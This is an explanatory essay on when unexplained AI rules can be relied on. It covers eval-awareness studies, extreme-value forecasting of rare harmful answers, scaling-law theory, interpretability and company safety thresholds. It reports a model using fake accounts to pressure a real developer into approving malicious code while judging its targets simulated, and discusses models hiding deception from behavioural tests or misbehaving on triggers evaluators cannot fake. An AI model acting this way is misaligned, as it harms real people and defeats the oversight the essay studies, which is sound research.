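*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, makes the most substantial case against treating awareness of being tested as a single danger. It compares how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models that behave well only when watched would be expected to do better. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions for the correct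 purpose and an incorrect one.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar result for a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries.

This may explain why one added line had such an effect on Fable 5.2. The line mentioned a test and also revealed that the test was about behaviour. If so, how often a model suspects a test is a poor predictor, and evaluators should record what the model thinks they are measuring. The finding isn't very reassuring, because tests still differ from real use and can now err in either direction. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

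A model that mistakes real people for part of a test can be dangerous too. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in set-ups where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

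They recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence even if the model's reasoning calls the situation simulated. This seems right, because the model could behave the same way on a real task that it mistakes for a simulation. Good conduct is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

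*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* recommends making tests resemble real use more closely and keeping information about tests out of training data. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation takes the first approach. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how developers take real conversations from a recent product, remove identifying details, and replay their openings with the new model to see how it behaves. But real conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get them, so these evaluators can't easily use the method to make the independent forecasts they need.

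### Failures too rare to see

A developer might send a model 1,000 requests for instructions to make a poison gas and get 1,000 refusals. The model could still give a harmful answer when the public sends billions of requests. Even a request it refused in the test may produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the request's elicitation probability, p. They use the highest values of p in a small test to forecast the highest value in a much larger set of requests.

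1. Measure p for every request in the test. For one particular harmful sentence, developers can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each piece of text, without sampling thousands of answers.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them against the logarithm of n, where 1 in n requests scores at least that high.
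4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in real use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. The largest values of many quantities follow one of three patterns, and the line is straight in one of them, the Gumbel pattern. Jones and colleagues assume this pattern applies.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the logarithm of p by the same factor. In the invented example below, a developer has measured the first two rows. Going from 100 requests to 1,000 multiplies the base-10 logarithm of p by 0.75, from −4 to −3, and the later rows use the same factor.

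| Number of requests | Chance that the worst one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 50 |

Many small risks can also add up, even if no single request is bad. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. Since 72% were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been off by far more than the average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest, was wrong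 by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. It also made the more dangerous mistake, underestimating the risk, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

In a smaller trial that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts. The method was also used to forecast how likely a model was to choose multiple-choice options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, under many different instructions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.14 in the cases where a developer needs a forecast, which are those where the misaligned answer had never been the more likely one in the small test.

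Errors of this size are acceptable in an early warning but too large for a guarantee that a failure won't occur. The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would take six. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend that far with only slightly more extrapolation on the chart, which seems optimistic given that the number of orders of magnitude would double.

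The method assumes that each kind of request is as common in the test as in use. This can fail because attackers adapt to a model's refusals and customers find uses that nobody tested. Replaying recent conversations would help, but those conversations were with an older model, so they would include few of the uses that only the new one makes possible. A failure might also need an unusual trigger that appears in none of the test requests. The ten highest scores would then not reflect it, and the line could still look perfectly straight.

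Elicitation probabilities also apply to only one version of a model, so a developer who updates the model has to measure them again. If the model responds differently to requests it recognises as tests, the measured probabilities may be wrong for real use from the start, and a larger test of the same kind won't correct them. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release, on the requests people actually send. Each forecast would then only have to reach a little way ahead, and developers would have a chance to notice when the requests had changed.

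## Is there a theory that explains the AI rules?

Developers who keep measuring can find out that a rule has stopped working, but with a good theory they could predict the failure. To match Bohr's theory of the atom, a theory of the AI rules would have to derive their fitted numbers from independent measurements, show where the rules fail and predict something new, as Bohr's did when it led physicists to deuterium.

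The law for pretraining loss comes closest to having such a theory. Theorists have concentrated on its exponents, such as the β in 1/D^β, where D is the number of tokens in the training data. The exponents for language models are awkward decimals, unlike the exact 2 in Balmer's formula, and Simon and colleagues note that they don't look like the simple fractions an elementary argument might produce.

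### Power laws from power laws

A relation like 1/D^β is called a power law. Each doubling of D reduces its value by the same fraction. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) traced the power law in loss to a power law in the data.

They converted small colour photographs and Wikipedia articles into lists of numbers. As in principal component analysis, they then found the independent directions in which the data vary and ranked them from most to least variable. From about the tenth direction onwards, the variation in direction i was roughly proportional to 1/i^(1+α), where α is positive. The remaining directions never became just noise, so a model could always gain a little by learning one more.

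As a simplification, suppose a model has learned the first n directions and its loss is the total variation in all the others. The sum of 1/i^(1+α) over every direction after the nth is about 1/(αn^α), so the loss falls as 1/n^α.

The number of features a model has (quantities it computes from the input) or the number of training examples, whichever is smaller, limits how many directions it can learn. This is why enlarging a model stops helping when data run short. The features also have to be nonlinear. Maloney and colleagues got no new directions when they computed extra features as weighted sums of the inputs, but the power law extended further when they also set every negative result to zero.

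They then solved the mathematics for artificial data and a model whose features are random and fixed, so training only sets their weights. In this model, the number of features and the number of training examples should grow at the same rate, as Hoffmann's group had found for real language models. The artificial data come from a fixed number of hidden features, and the law breaks down once the model or the training set is larger than that number. But Maloney and colleagues did not know what the number would be for real text, so a developer can't use their theory to predict whether the next model will reach such a limit, if one exists.

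The theory also explains the power law in loss by assuming another in the data. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) works out how random nonlinear features pass on the data's power law, but it too assumes that power law. The assumption may not be necessary. Cagnetta and colleagues cite work by Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, who found power laws in loss for artificial data with no explicit power law, such as random walks on networks.

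### A formula with two unknowns

Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, derive an exponent that also depends on what the model has to learn. They analyse kernel ridge regression, a method that fits a smooth function to n noisy examples. A setting, λ, controls how strongly it smooths. Leaving out constants, the error has two parts:

error = λ^(2s) + (1/n) × λ^(−1/b).

The first part is the detail that the method smooths away, and the second is the noise that it mistakes for detail. The number s describes how regular the true function is. The number b describes how steeply the variation in the data falls from one direction to the next, in proportion to 1/i^b. (Bi and Calhoun write β for b, and print the fall as 1/i^(1/β), but their result requires 1/i^β.)

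More smoothing increases the first part and reduces the second. The best λ keeps them in balance, which makes λ^(2s + 1/b) proportional to 1/n. Putting this back into the first part gives an error proportional to 1/n^α, with

α = 2s / (2s + 1/b).

If s is 0.5, α is 0.67 when b is 2 and 0.8 when b is 4, so extra examples help more when the data have a steeper fall. Bi and Calhoun call 1/b the redundancy of the data. It follows that the source with the slowest fall sets the exponent for a mixture of data from several sources, and developers could check this.

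Whatever the value of b, the formula can give any exponent between 0 and 1 if s is chosen to fit. It therefore predicts nothing about language models unless someone measures both b and s for language, and the derivation only assumes them. The formula also applies most directly to models with fixed features. To extend it to models that learn their features, Bi and Calhoun assume that b stays within a narrow range during training, which is a large part of what a theory should explain.

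### Two measurements of language

Cagnetta and colleagues measured the numbers in their formula. Their theory covers training limited only by data. It starts from how far back in a text a model can usefully look, and it needs two statistics.

- **Uncertainty about the next token.** An ideal predictor becomes less uncertain as it sees more of the preceding text. With n preceding tokens, its uncertainty is above its lowest possible value by an amount proportional to 1/n^γ.
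- **Correlation between tokens.** Tokens close together depend on each other more than tokens far apart. The strength of the dependence at a distance of n tokens is proportional to 1/n^β. (This β is not the exponent in the loss law.)

The argument then takes three steps.

1. Anyone who estimates a correlation from P tokens of text gets a random error proportional to 1/√P.
2. A model can therefore detect the dependence between tokens n places apart only if 1/n^β is larger than roughly 1/√P. This makes the greatest useful distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)).
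3. A model that makes good use of everything within that distance has a loss above the minimum of 1/n^γ, where n is the distance. Substituting from step 2 gives 1/P^(γ/(2β)).

So the exponent for data should be γ/(2β). The table gives the values for two sets of text. The last column is calculated from the predicted exponent.

| Training text | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Share of loss above the minimum that ten times the text removes |
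|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by AI) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 35% |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 28% |

To test this, Cagnetta and colleagues trained models in the style of GPT-2 and Meta's Llama from scratch on different amounts of text. On WikiText, the exponent fitted to all 8 points of the loss curve agreed with the prediction within the margin of error. On TinyStories, it agreed when fitted to up to the first 10 of 12 points. Under the theory, the agreement should eventually end because the useful distance approaches the longest stretch of text the models can take in.

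They also tested the mechanism by plotting a separate loss curve for predictions from each number of preceding tokens. The curves were far apart, but they nearly coincided when rescaled using only γ and β. In one unexplained exception, the Llama-style model on TinyStories, the curves lined up better with β between 0.6 and 0.7, which would put the exponent between 0.23 and 0.27. That model's overall loss still fitted the original prediction.

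The formula has no free parameters, in the sense that nobody adjusted γ or β to match the loss curves it predicts. But its inputs are less independent than Bohr's were. β comes from counting tokens in the text. γ can't be found by counting, because there are far too many possible passages of even ten tokens, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained language models. Models of several quite different designs gave the same γ, so it does seem to be a property of the text. The researchers also had to make some choices, such as which power law to use for WikiText. Its correlations follow one up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and they used the first because their models had too little data to make use of tokens further back.

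That choice implies that the exponent for WikiText should change once a model has enough text to use longer distances. The theory should also fail for shallow networks, which are slow to learn what lies within the useful distance. Some other design might beat the predicted exponent. Convolutional networks, best known from image recognition, already learn simple artificial languages from less data than transformers, the design behind most language models.

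By Bohr's standard this is the best of the theories, but it gives only one of the five fitted numbers in the loss law. It doesn't give the exponent for model size or the constants that a developer would need to calculate a loss. It is also imprecise. Given the margin of error for WikiText, a thousandfold increase in text could leave anywhere from 32% to 45% of the loss above the minimum. Developers therefore have the same reason to keep using fitted values that spectroscopists had after 1913. The experiments also reached useful distances of only a few tens of tokens. Leading models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once, and nobody knows whether the theory holds at that scale.

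### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues see results like these as the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would predict averages over a whole network, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Unlike astronomers and spectroscopists, AI researchers can record every number in a network at every step of training and then train it again with one thing changed. Nothing about the process is hidden, so Simon and colleagues think the difficulty is its complexity.

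One of their examples shows how a regularity can be found first and explained later. Training moves a model's parameters downhill on its loss in small steps, whose size depends on the learning rate, η. When each step uses all the training data, the sharpest curvature of the loss usually rises to about 2/η and stays there. The 2 comes from simple algebra. In a valley of curvature k, a step takes the model from position x, measured from the bottom, to (1 − ηk)x. If k is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further away than it started. Theorists later showed that training doesn't diverge because the growing oscillations push the model towards flatter parts of the loss, which brings the curvature back down. Why the curvature rises is still an open problem for realistic networks.

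Simon and colleagues also compare the scaling laws with early laws of physics such as Kepler's. The comparison is less persuasive because their examples leave out regularities that failed, such as the Titius-Bode rule. A better argument is that very different networks often reach similar performance and even form similar internal representations, which suggests a common cause. Simon and colleagues treat predicting the exponents as a decisive test, and acknowledge that no theory yet passes it across realistic settings.

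*Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the case that there will be some theory is stronger than the case that it will be broad or useful. According to the post, theorists have mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew. The main practical success is a method for choosing training settings on a small model and reusing them on a large one, and engineers could have found it by experiment or from a much simpler model. The post also objects that learning mechanics does not try to uncover the algorithms a particular network has learned, which someone auditing the network would want to know.

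A commenter replied that if sophisticated accounts of the learning process explain so little about leading models, the important complexity is probably in the data. The critic answered that experiments in 2016 had already suggested this by showing that networks can memorise random labels, and asked why a theory of data would be any more useful.

Cagnetta and colleagues give the commenter some support, since their two statistics describe the text and yield numerical predictions that experiments could have contradicted. But the critic's point about usefulness still holds, because a developer who can already fit the exponent gains little from an approximate derivation of it unless the theory also shows when the exponent will change.

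### Why a theory of loss is not a theory of ability

All of these derivations concern the average error, which can barely change even when almost any particular ability improves greatly. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to an addition problem. If a model's probability of the right answer on those tokens rises from 1% to 99%, its average loss falls by less than 0.0005. A theory could therefore predict the loss to three decimal places without predicting the improvement in addition.

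Cagnetta and colleagues come closest to deriving something more specific. Their theory predicts how much text a model needs before it can use a word at a given distance. On TinyStories, a model should need about 3.4 times as much text to use a word twice as far away. This is a prediction about what a model can do, but it is far from predicting whether a model can repair software.

Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 how a model's loss could fall smoothly while its abilities appear suddenly, an idea that Cagnetta and colleagues mention. Suppose a model learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, starting with those that text requires most often, and that text requires the kth piece with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). After the model has learned n pieces, the combined frequency of the rest falls as 1/n^α, by the same calculation as for directions in the data. The average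 loss can therefore fall smoothly even if the model learns each piece abruptly. Theorists have proved versions of this for several simplified problems. But forecasting when a model will learn to add would require knowing where addition comes in the order, which can't be worked out from the smooth average.

Simon and colleagues do not derive this step. Their ten open problems include predicting the exponents of the loss law, but not predicting particular abilities from the loss. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They place mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find the working parts inside a trained network, between the two. They compare it to biology and describe it as still "largely a qualitative science".

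### What interpretability can supply

Interpretability researchers look for mechanisms that might explain the AI rules, but two leading teams have moved away from seeking a complete explanation. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into components. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly.

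Lindsey attributes the change partly to urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of what it is doing. Investigations of AI misconduct also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Translating a model's internal activity into text is also turning out to be more feasible than fully explaining its mechanisms, which has proved difficult.

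*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The other learns to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activity. Training does not directly reward the description for being true or readable, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

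This could help with one of the rules' known failures. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, evaluators who can detect the suspicion can examine cases with and without it separately. They would then know one condition on which their rule depends, which is part of what they would learn from a mechanism. They still could not derive how often the model will misbehave, and they can only read the activity of a model that already exists. Lindsey does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

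Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire are more hopeful that a full explanation is possible. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers can now understand most neurons, the small units that make up a network, in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many in the field had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron because they have too few neurons to give each concept its own. Cammarata attributes this to ordinary design faults in early networks. In the last layer of one well-known image model, almost no neurons were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after design improvements that left the model's size and training data unchanged. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons in language models can also have concise descriptions and predictable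 behaviour.

Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in it. If it holds up, researchers would have something like the list of parts that Michaud's idea lacks, and they could watch which parts form during training before a model learns to add. To forecast a larger model's abilities, they would also need to work out which parts it will form that the smaller one never did.

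## When may an unexplained rule be acted on?

No theory yet shows where the AI rules stop holding, so developers have to decide when to rely on them without knowing their limits. As Rudner's examples of medicine and belt buckles showed, whether to rely on a rule depends on the decision it will inform as well as on the rule itself. Rough numbers make this principle easier to apply.

### The cost of being wrong

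Suppose a developer can either trust a rule or pay for a direct check, such as a trial training run or a team of experts who attack the model before its release. If the check would always catch a failure in time, the developer can rely on the rule alone when

chance that the rule fails × cost of the failure < cost of the check.

The table applies this to two invented cases.

| Decision | Chance that the rule fails | Cost of the failure | Expected loss | Cost of the check | Rely on the rule alone? |
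|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | 30% | $1 million | $300,000 | $2 million | Yes |
| Releasing a model | 2% | $1 billion | $20 million | $2 million | No |

The developer may use the rule for choosing data unchecked, even though it is 15 times as likely to fail as the rule for the release. A check costs twice as much as the mistake, so it would waste money even if the rule were certain to fail. The developer has to choose some data anyway, and a rule that picks the better of two options 70% of the time is better than choosing at random. For the release, a check is worth the money whenever the chance of failure is above 0.2%.

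This test counts the whole cost of a failure, whoever bears it, but a company may count only its own share. If customers and strangers would bear 95% of the billion dollars, the company's own expected loss is only $1 million, so it saves money by skipping the $2 million check. This is one reason to have laws that require checks.

Real checks also miss some failures, so a check's expected saving is the expected loss multiplied by the chance that it will catch the failure. A check that catches half of all failures would still save $10 million on average in the release case, but one that a model can reliably fool saves nothing.

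The calculation is least helpful for the worst outcomes. If a failure would cost a trillion dollars, the $2 million check is worth buying when the chance of failure is at least 1 in 500,000. Nobody can estimate the chance of a new kind of failure that precisely, and some losses can't sensibly be given a dollar value.

### What a track record can show

A rule's record of successes puts an upper limit on its chance of failure, p. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

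After 60 successes and no failures, the limit is therefore 5%. The true chance could be much lower, or even zero, but 60 successes are too few to establish that. In the release case, a 5% chance would mean an expected loss of $50 million. The rule would need about 1,500 successes in a row to bring the limit down to 0.2%, the point at which the check is no longer worth its price.

Independent tests of a rule are hard to get. If a developer correctly predicts one model's scores on 60 benchmarks, a single lucky guess about the model's loss might explain most of those successes, and the 60 together would then be little stronger evidence than one.

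Even a long and independent record applies only to cases like those in it. The calculation assumes that the next case comes from the same population, as Mill required, and a much larger model does not. A developer could more fairly count each past jump from one generation of models to the next as a single trial. But five successful jumps leave an upper limit of 45% on the failure rate, and the sixth could still differ from all of them.

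The same difficulty affects arguments about safety. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists experience with earlier models among its reasons for thinking that its current ones have no severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment. If a company had 20 earlier models and was sure that all were sound, the upper limit on the chance that the next one is unsound would be 14%. Experience alone is therefore weak support, and Anthropic also argues from how it trained the models and what its assessments found. It acknowledges that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

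### Is testing behaviour enough?

People who favour behavioural testing can point out that a model's behaviour is what matters, and that tests measure it without depending on a theory. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They gave heart patients encainide because of a plausible mechanism, and stopped after a trial found that more patients died on the drug than on placebo. Developers can also test broadly and repeat the tests after each update. The more situations they cover, the fewer cases in real use require extrapolation.

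In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, even Hubinger (2023), a leading critic, accepts behavioural tests as a way to find out what a model can do. A follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?*, repeats that they are probably adequate for this. Evaluators can train a model on a task to bring out its full ability. To hide that ability, the model would have to keep doing badly while training pushed it to do well, which Hubinger thinks would be quite difficult.

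Hubinger's objection concerns tests of alignment. A model that only pretends to have the goals its developers intended already behaves well in training, so training does not push it to reveal itself. A tester then has to outwit a capable model that is trying not to be caught. Preventing deception may not require this, so detecting it could be the harder problem. Hubinger also worries that if regulators count a model as safe once it passes behavioural tests, companies will have little reason to do more.

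Hubinger would therefore also evaluate developers, who would have to show that they understand what sort of model they have trained and why training produced it. The more capable the model, the more understanding they would have to show. Behavioural tests would remain, partly because they could find the first deceptive model for researchers to study.

Hubinger acknowledges that nobody knows how a developer could prove this understanding. One candidate is causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation of a network by altering whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking that the behaviour stays the same. But an explanation that treats every part of the network as relevant would pass trivially. According to a commenter, researchers at Redwood Research were trying to prevent this by penalising large explanations. Another candidate is the auditing game, in which investigators have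 to tell different models apart, but this measures how good their tools are rather than how well they understand a particular model.

Hubinger also considers judging developers by how well they predict a model's behaviour in new situations, but rejects this for two reasons. First, good predictions on cases that evaluators can test may not carry over to the dangerous case they are worried about. For example, a model might misbehave only after seeing something that evaluators can't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. Second, people can predict a model's behaviour well without understanding the model. They could train a similar model and watch what it does, which is close to what developers do when they extrapolate from small models. If he is right, even a perfect record of forecasting benchmark scores would not show that a developer understands its models.

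This is a strong argument against treating good forecasts as proof of safety, but it gives regulators little to enforce. Interpretability teams at two leading companies have moved away from seeking complete explanations, so strictly requiring understanding would in effect forbid new models, which some people would welcome. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* proposes that, in a world with a mature science of AI, regulators should license more capable systems only to developers who fully understand their existing ones. It also suggests that researchers could demonstrate understanding by writing small programs by hand that do what trained networks do, or by identifying strange failures before anyone finds them by trial and error. These tests would be harder to pass by imitation than a forecasting contest.

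In a later comment, Hubinger suggested a weaker version, in which companies might only have to explain, after each failure, exactly why it happened. This would still be demanding, and explaining every past failure would be decent evidence about the next one. But it works only while people can recover from the failures.

### Theories fail too

Understanding a mechanism doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. *AI as a science* uses the example of Newton's mechanics, which made very accurate predictions for two centuries. At 1% of the speed of light, Newton's formula for a moving object's energy is wrong by less than 0.01%. At 90% of the speed of light, the object has more than three times the energy that the formula gives. Even a large number of tests at low speeds would hardly have revealed this error.

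One of the few warnings was a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Le Verrier attributed it to an unknown planet, as he had correctly done for irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. This time there was no such planet, and physicists needed Einstein's theory of gravity to explain Mercury's orbit.

So people who ask for a mechanism can't reasonably expect it to provide certainty, but it does give them a list of conditions to check, such as the charge and mass of the nucleus in Bohr's theory. A developer with even a partial mechanism could check such conditions before each extrapolation. Under the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, for example, the developer could check whether correlations in the training text keep weakening at the same rate over longer distances.

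### Boilers before thermodynamics

Engineers have often made machines safer without a theory. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) describes how inventors improved steam engines by tinkering and ran them at ever higher pressures. In 1817 the boiler of a steamboat exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A committee of the House of Commons investigated and recommended safety valves, pressure tests before use, and boilers made of wrought iron instead of cast iron. Thermodynamics came decades later, followed by an explanation of heat in terms of moving molecules.

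Hoogland compares these measures with designing models that are easier to interpret, adding guardrails and testing for dangerous abilities before release. He concludes that such tests will not be enough in the long run and that researchers need a theory of how training data shape a model. But the history also supports acting before there is a theory. A safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whether or not its maker has a correct theory of heat, and passengers would have been worse off if Parliament had waited for one. Existing theory can even hinder progress. A commenter on *AI as a science* points out that the Wright brothers began with the published aerodynamic data, found much of it wrong, and made progress by collecting their own.

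Inspectors could test a boiler at a higher pressure than it would carry in use, so ordinary use fell within the tested range. Evaluators can do something similar with an AI model by removing its safeguards or giving it far more attempts than a real attacker would have. But they can't test it with more power than it will have in use. *AI as a science* gives the example of testing a future dictator by putting him in mock charge of a town where the townspeople can still beat him up. His good behaviour there reveals little about what he will do with an army.

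A boiler explosion was also obvious, and its damage was limited. Survivors could examine the wreck and change the design of the next boiler. Learning from accidents is reasonable for AI failures of this kind, such as a faulty program that a customer notices and reports, but not for failures that stay hidden or that nobody can undo.

### A computing threshold in law

The European Union has written an unexplained rule into law. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful models, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

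No mechanism connects 10²⁵ operations with danger. Lawmakers relied on the fact that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that developers can estimate compute before training begins. The rule only crudely predicts what a particular model can do, because developers differ in how much capability they get from the same compute.

But the Act uses the prediction from compute only to decide which models need a closer look, which requires much less reliability than using it as proof that a model is dangerous or safe. If the prediction flags a harmless model, the developer pays for an unnecessary evaluation and can argue that the model should be exempt. Missing a dangerous model is worse, but the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

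The level of ability that the threshold corresponds to also changes over time. If the gains that Patel and Han found from better text and better training recipes multiply and also apply to large models, a developer in 2025 could match a 2019-style model trained with 10²⁵ operations using only about 2 × 10²³. A fixed threshold would then miss increasingly capable models, though the Commission has the power to amend it. Because the law uses compute, developers could also keep a model just below the threshold, which would make compute a worse guide to ability there.

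### Tests and forecasts in company policy

AI companies also set thresholds for themselves, usually in terms of what a model can do. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, such frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California and the EU. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

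To keep that promise, the company had to know how far away the next level was. Its tests were supposed to leave enough margin to scale a model up sixfold without reaching that level unnoticed. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of changes to the policy that it acknowledged in October 2024 that its techniques could not confidently predict this margin, and that in one area it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, a pattern that is itself an unexplained rule.

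Under the version of its policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic could release a model that was far enough below the thresholds. It could also release one that had crossed a threshold, if stronger safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment had confirmed they were sufficient. By February 2026 the company was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and it thought the judgements were too subjective. It had therefore already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This fits the decision test well, because it is sensible to check when nobody can estimate the chance of failure and a check is practical.

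The current wording explicitly allows forecasts. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July, the company can reach the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" AI progress at double its rate without significant help from AI, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if models normally improved as much in a year as they would from a ninefold increase in scale, a year at the doubled rate would match an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

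*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company expects its research to go.

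Outsiders had already disagreed about the observed rate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private version of Anthropic's report implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier rate. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) read METR's later findings as showing that it had crossed the threshold by then.

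Acting on the forecast seems right here, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research that caused it, and Anthropic has admitted that it once noticed an acceleration only afterwards. If the forecast is wrong, the company will have tightened security, logged its AI development more fully and sought outside review sooner than it needed to. The same forecast would be much too weak to justify dropping a safeguard.

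Two features of the arrangement are less reassuring. Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic is committed to its own planned measures, but it treats the more demanding ones as recommendations for the whole industry and doesn't promise to follow them alone. It does promise to delay development where necessary if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor. Outsiders also can't judge the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

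### Making reliance safer

People who have to use an unexplained rule can reduce the harm when it fails. An easy first step is to publish predictions before the results exist, as Ruan and colleagues did with their formulas in 2024, and to state in advance how the predictions will be scored. This prevents anyone from quietly adjusting the rule or forgetting its failures.

Anthropic has done something similar with a safety goal. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company set a target date of 1 January 2027, described its confidence as moderate and explained how it would judge success. It marked the goal complete in October. A goal is easier to meet than a forecast because the company can work harder to reach it, and here the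 company also graded itself. Still, readers can hold the company to a date and a criterion, which they can't do with an expectation that has neither.

Forecasters should also give ranges. Of twenty published 80% ranges, about 16 should contain the true value, and if only ten do, users know to trust the forecasts less. A range also shows when a question has no clear answer yet. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. A threshold of 2 lies well inside that interval, so further argument about whether progress has reached 1.97 or 2.03 is unlikely to help. A cautious company would act when the upper end of the range crosses the threshold, much earlier than a company that waited for the lower end.

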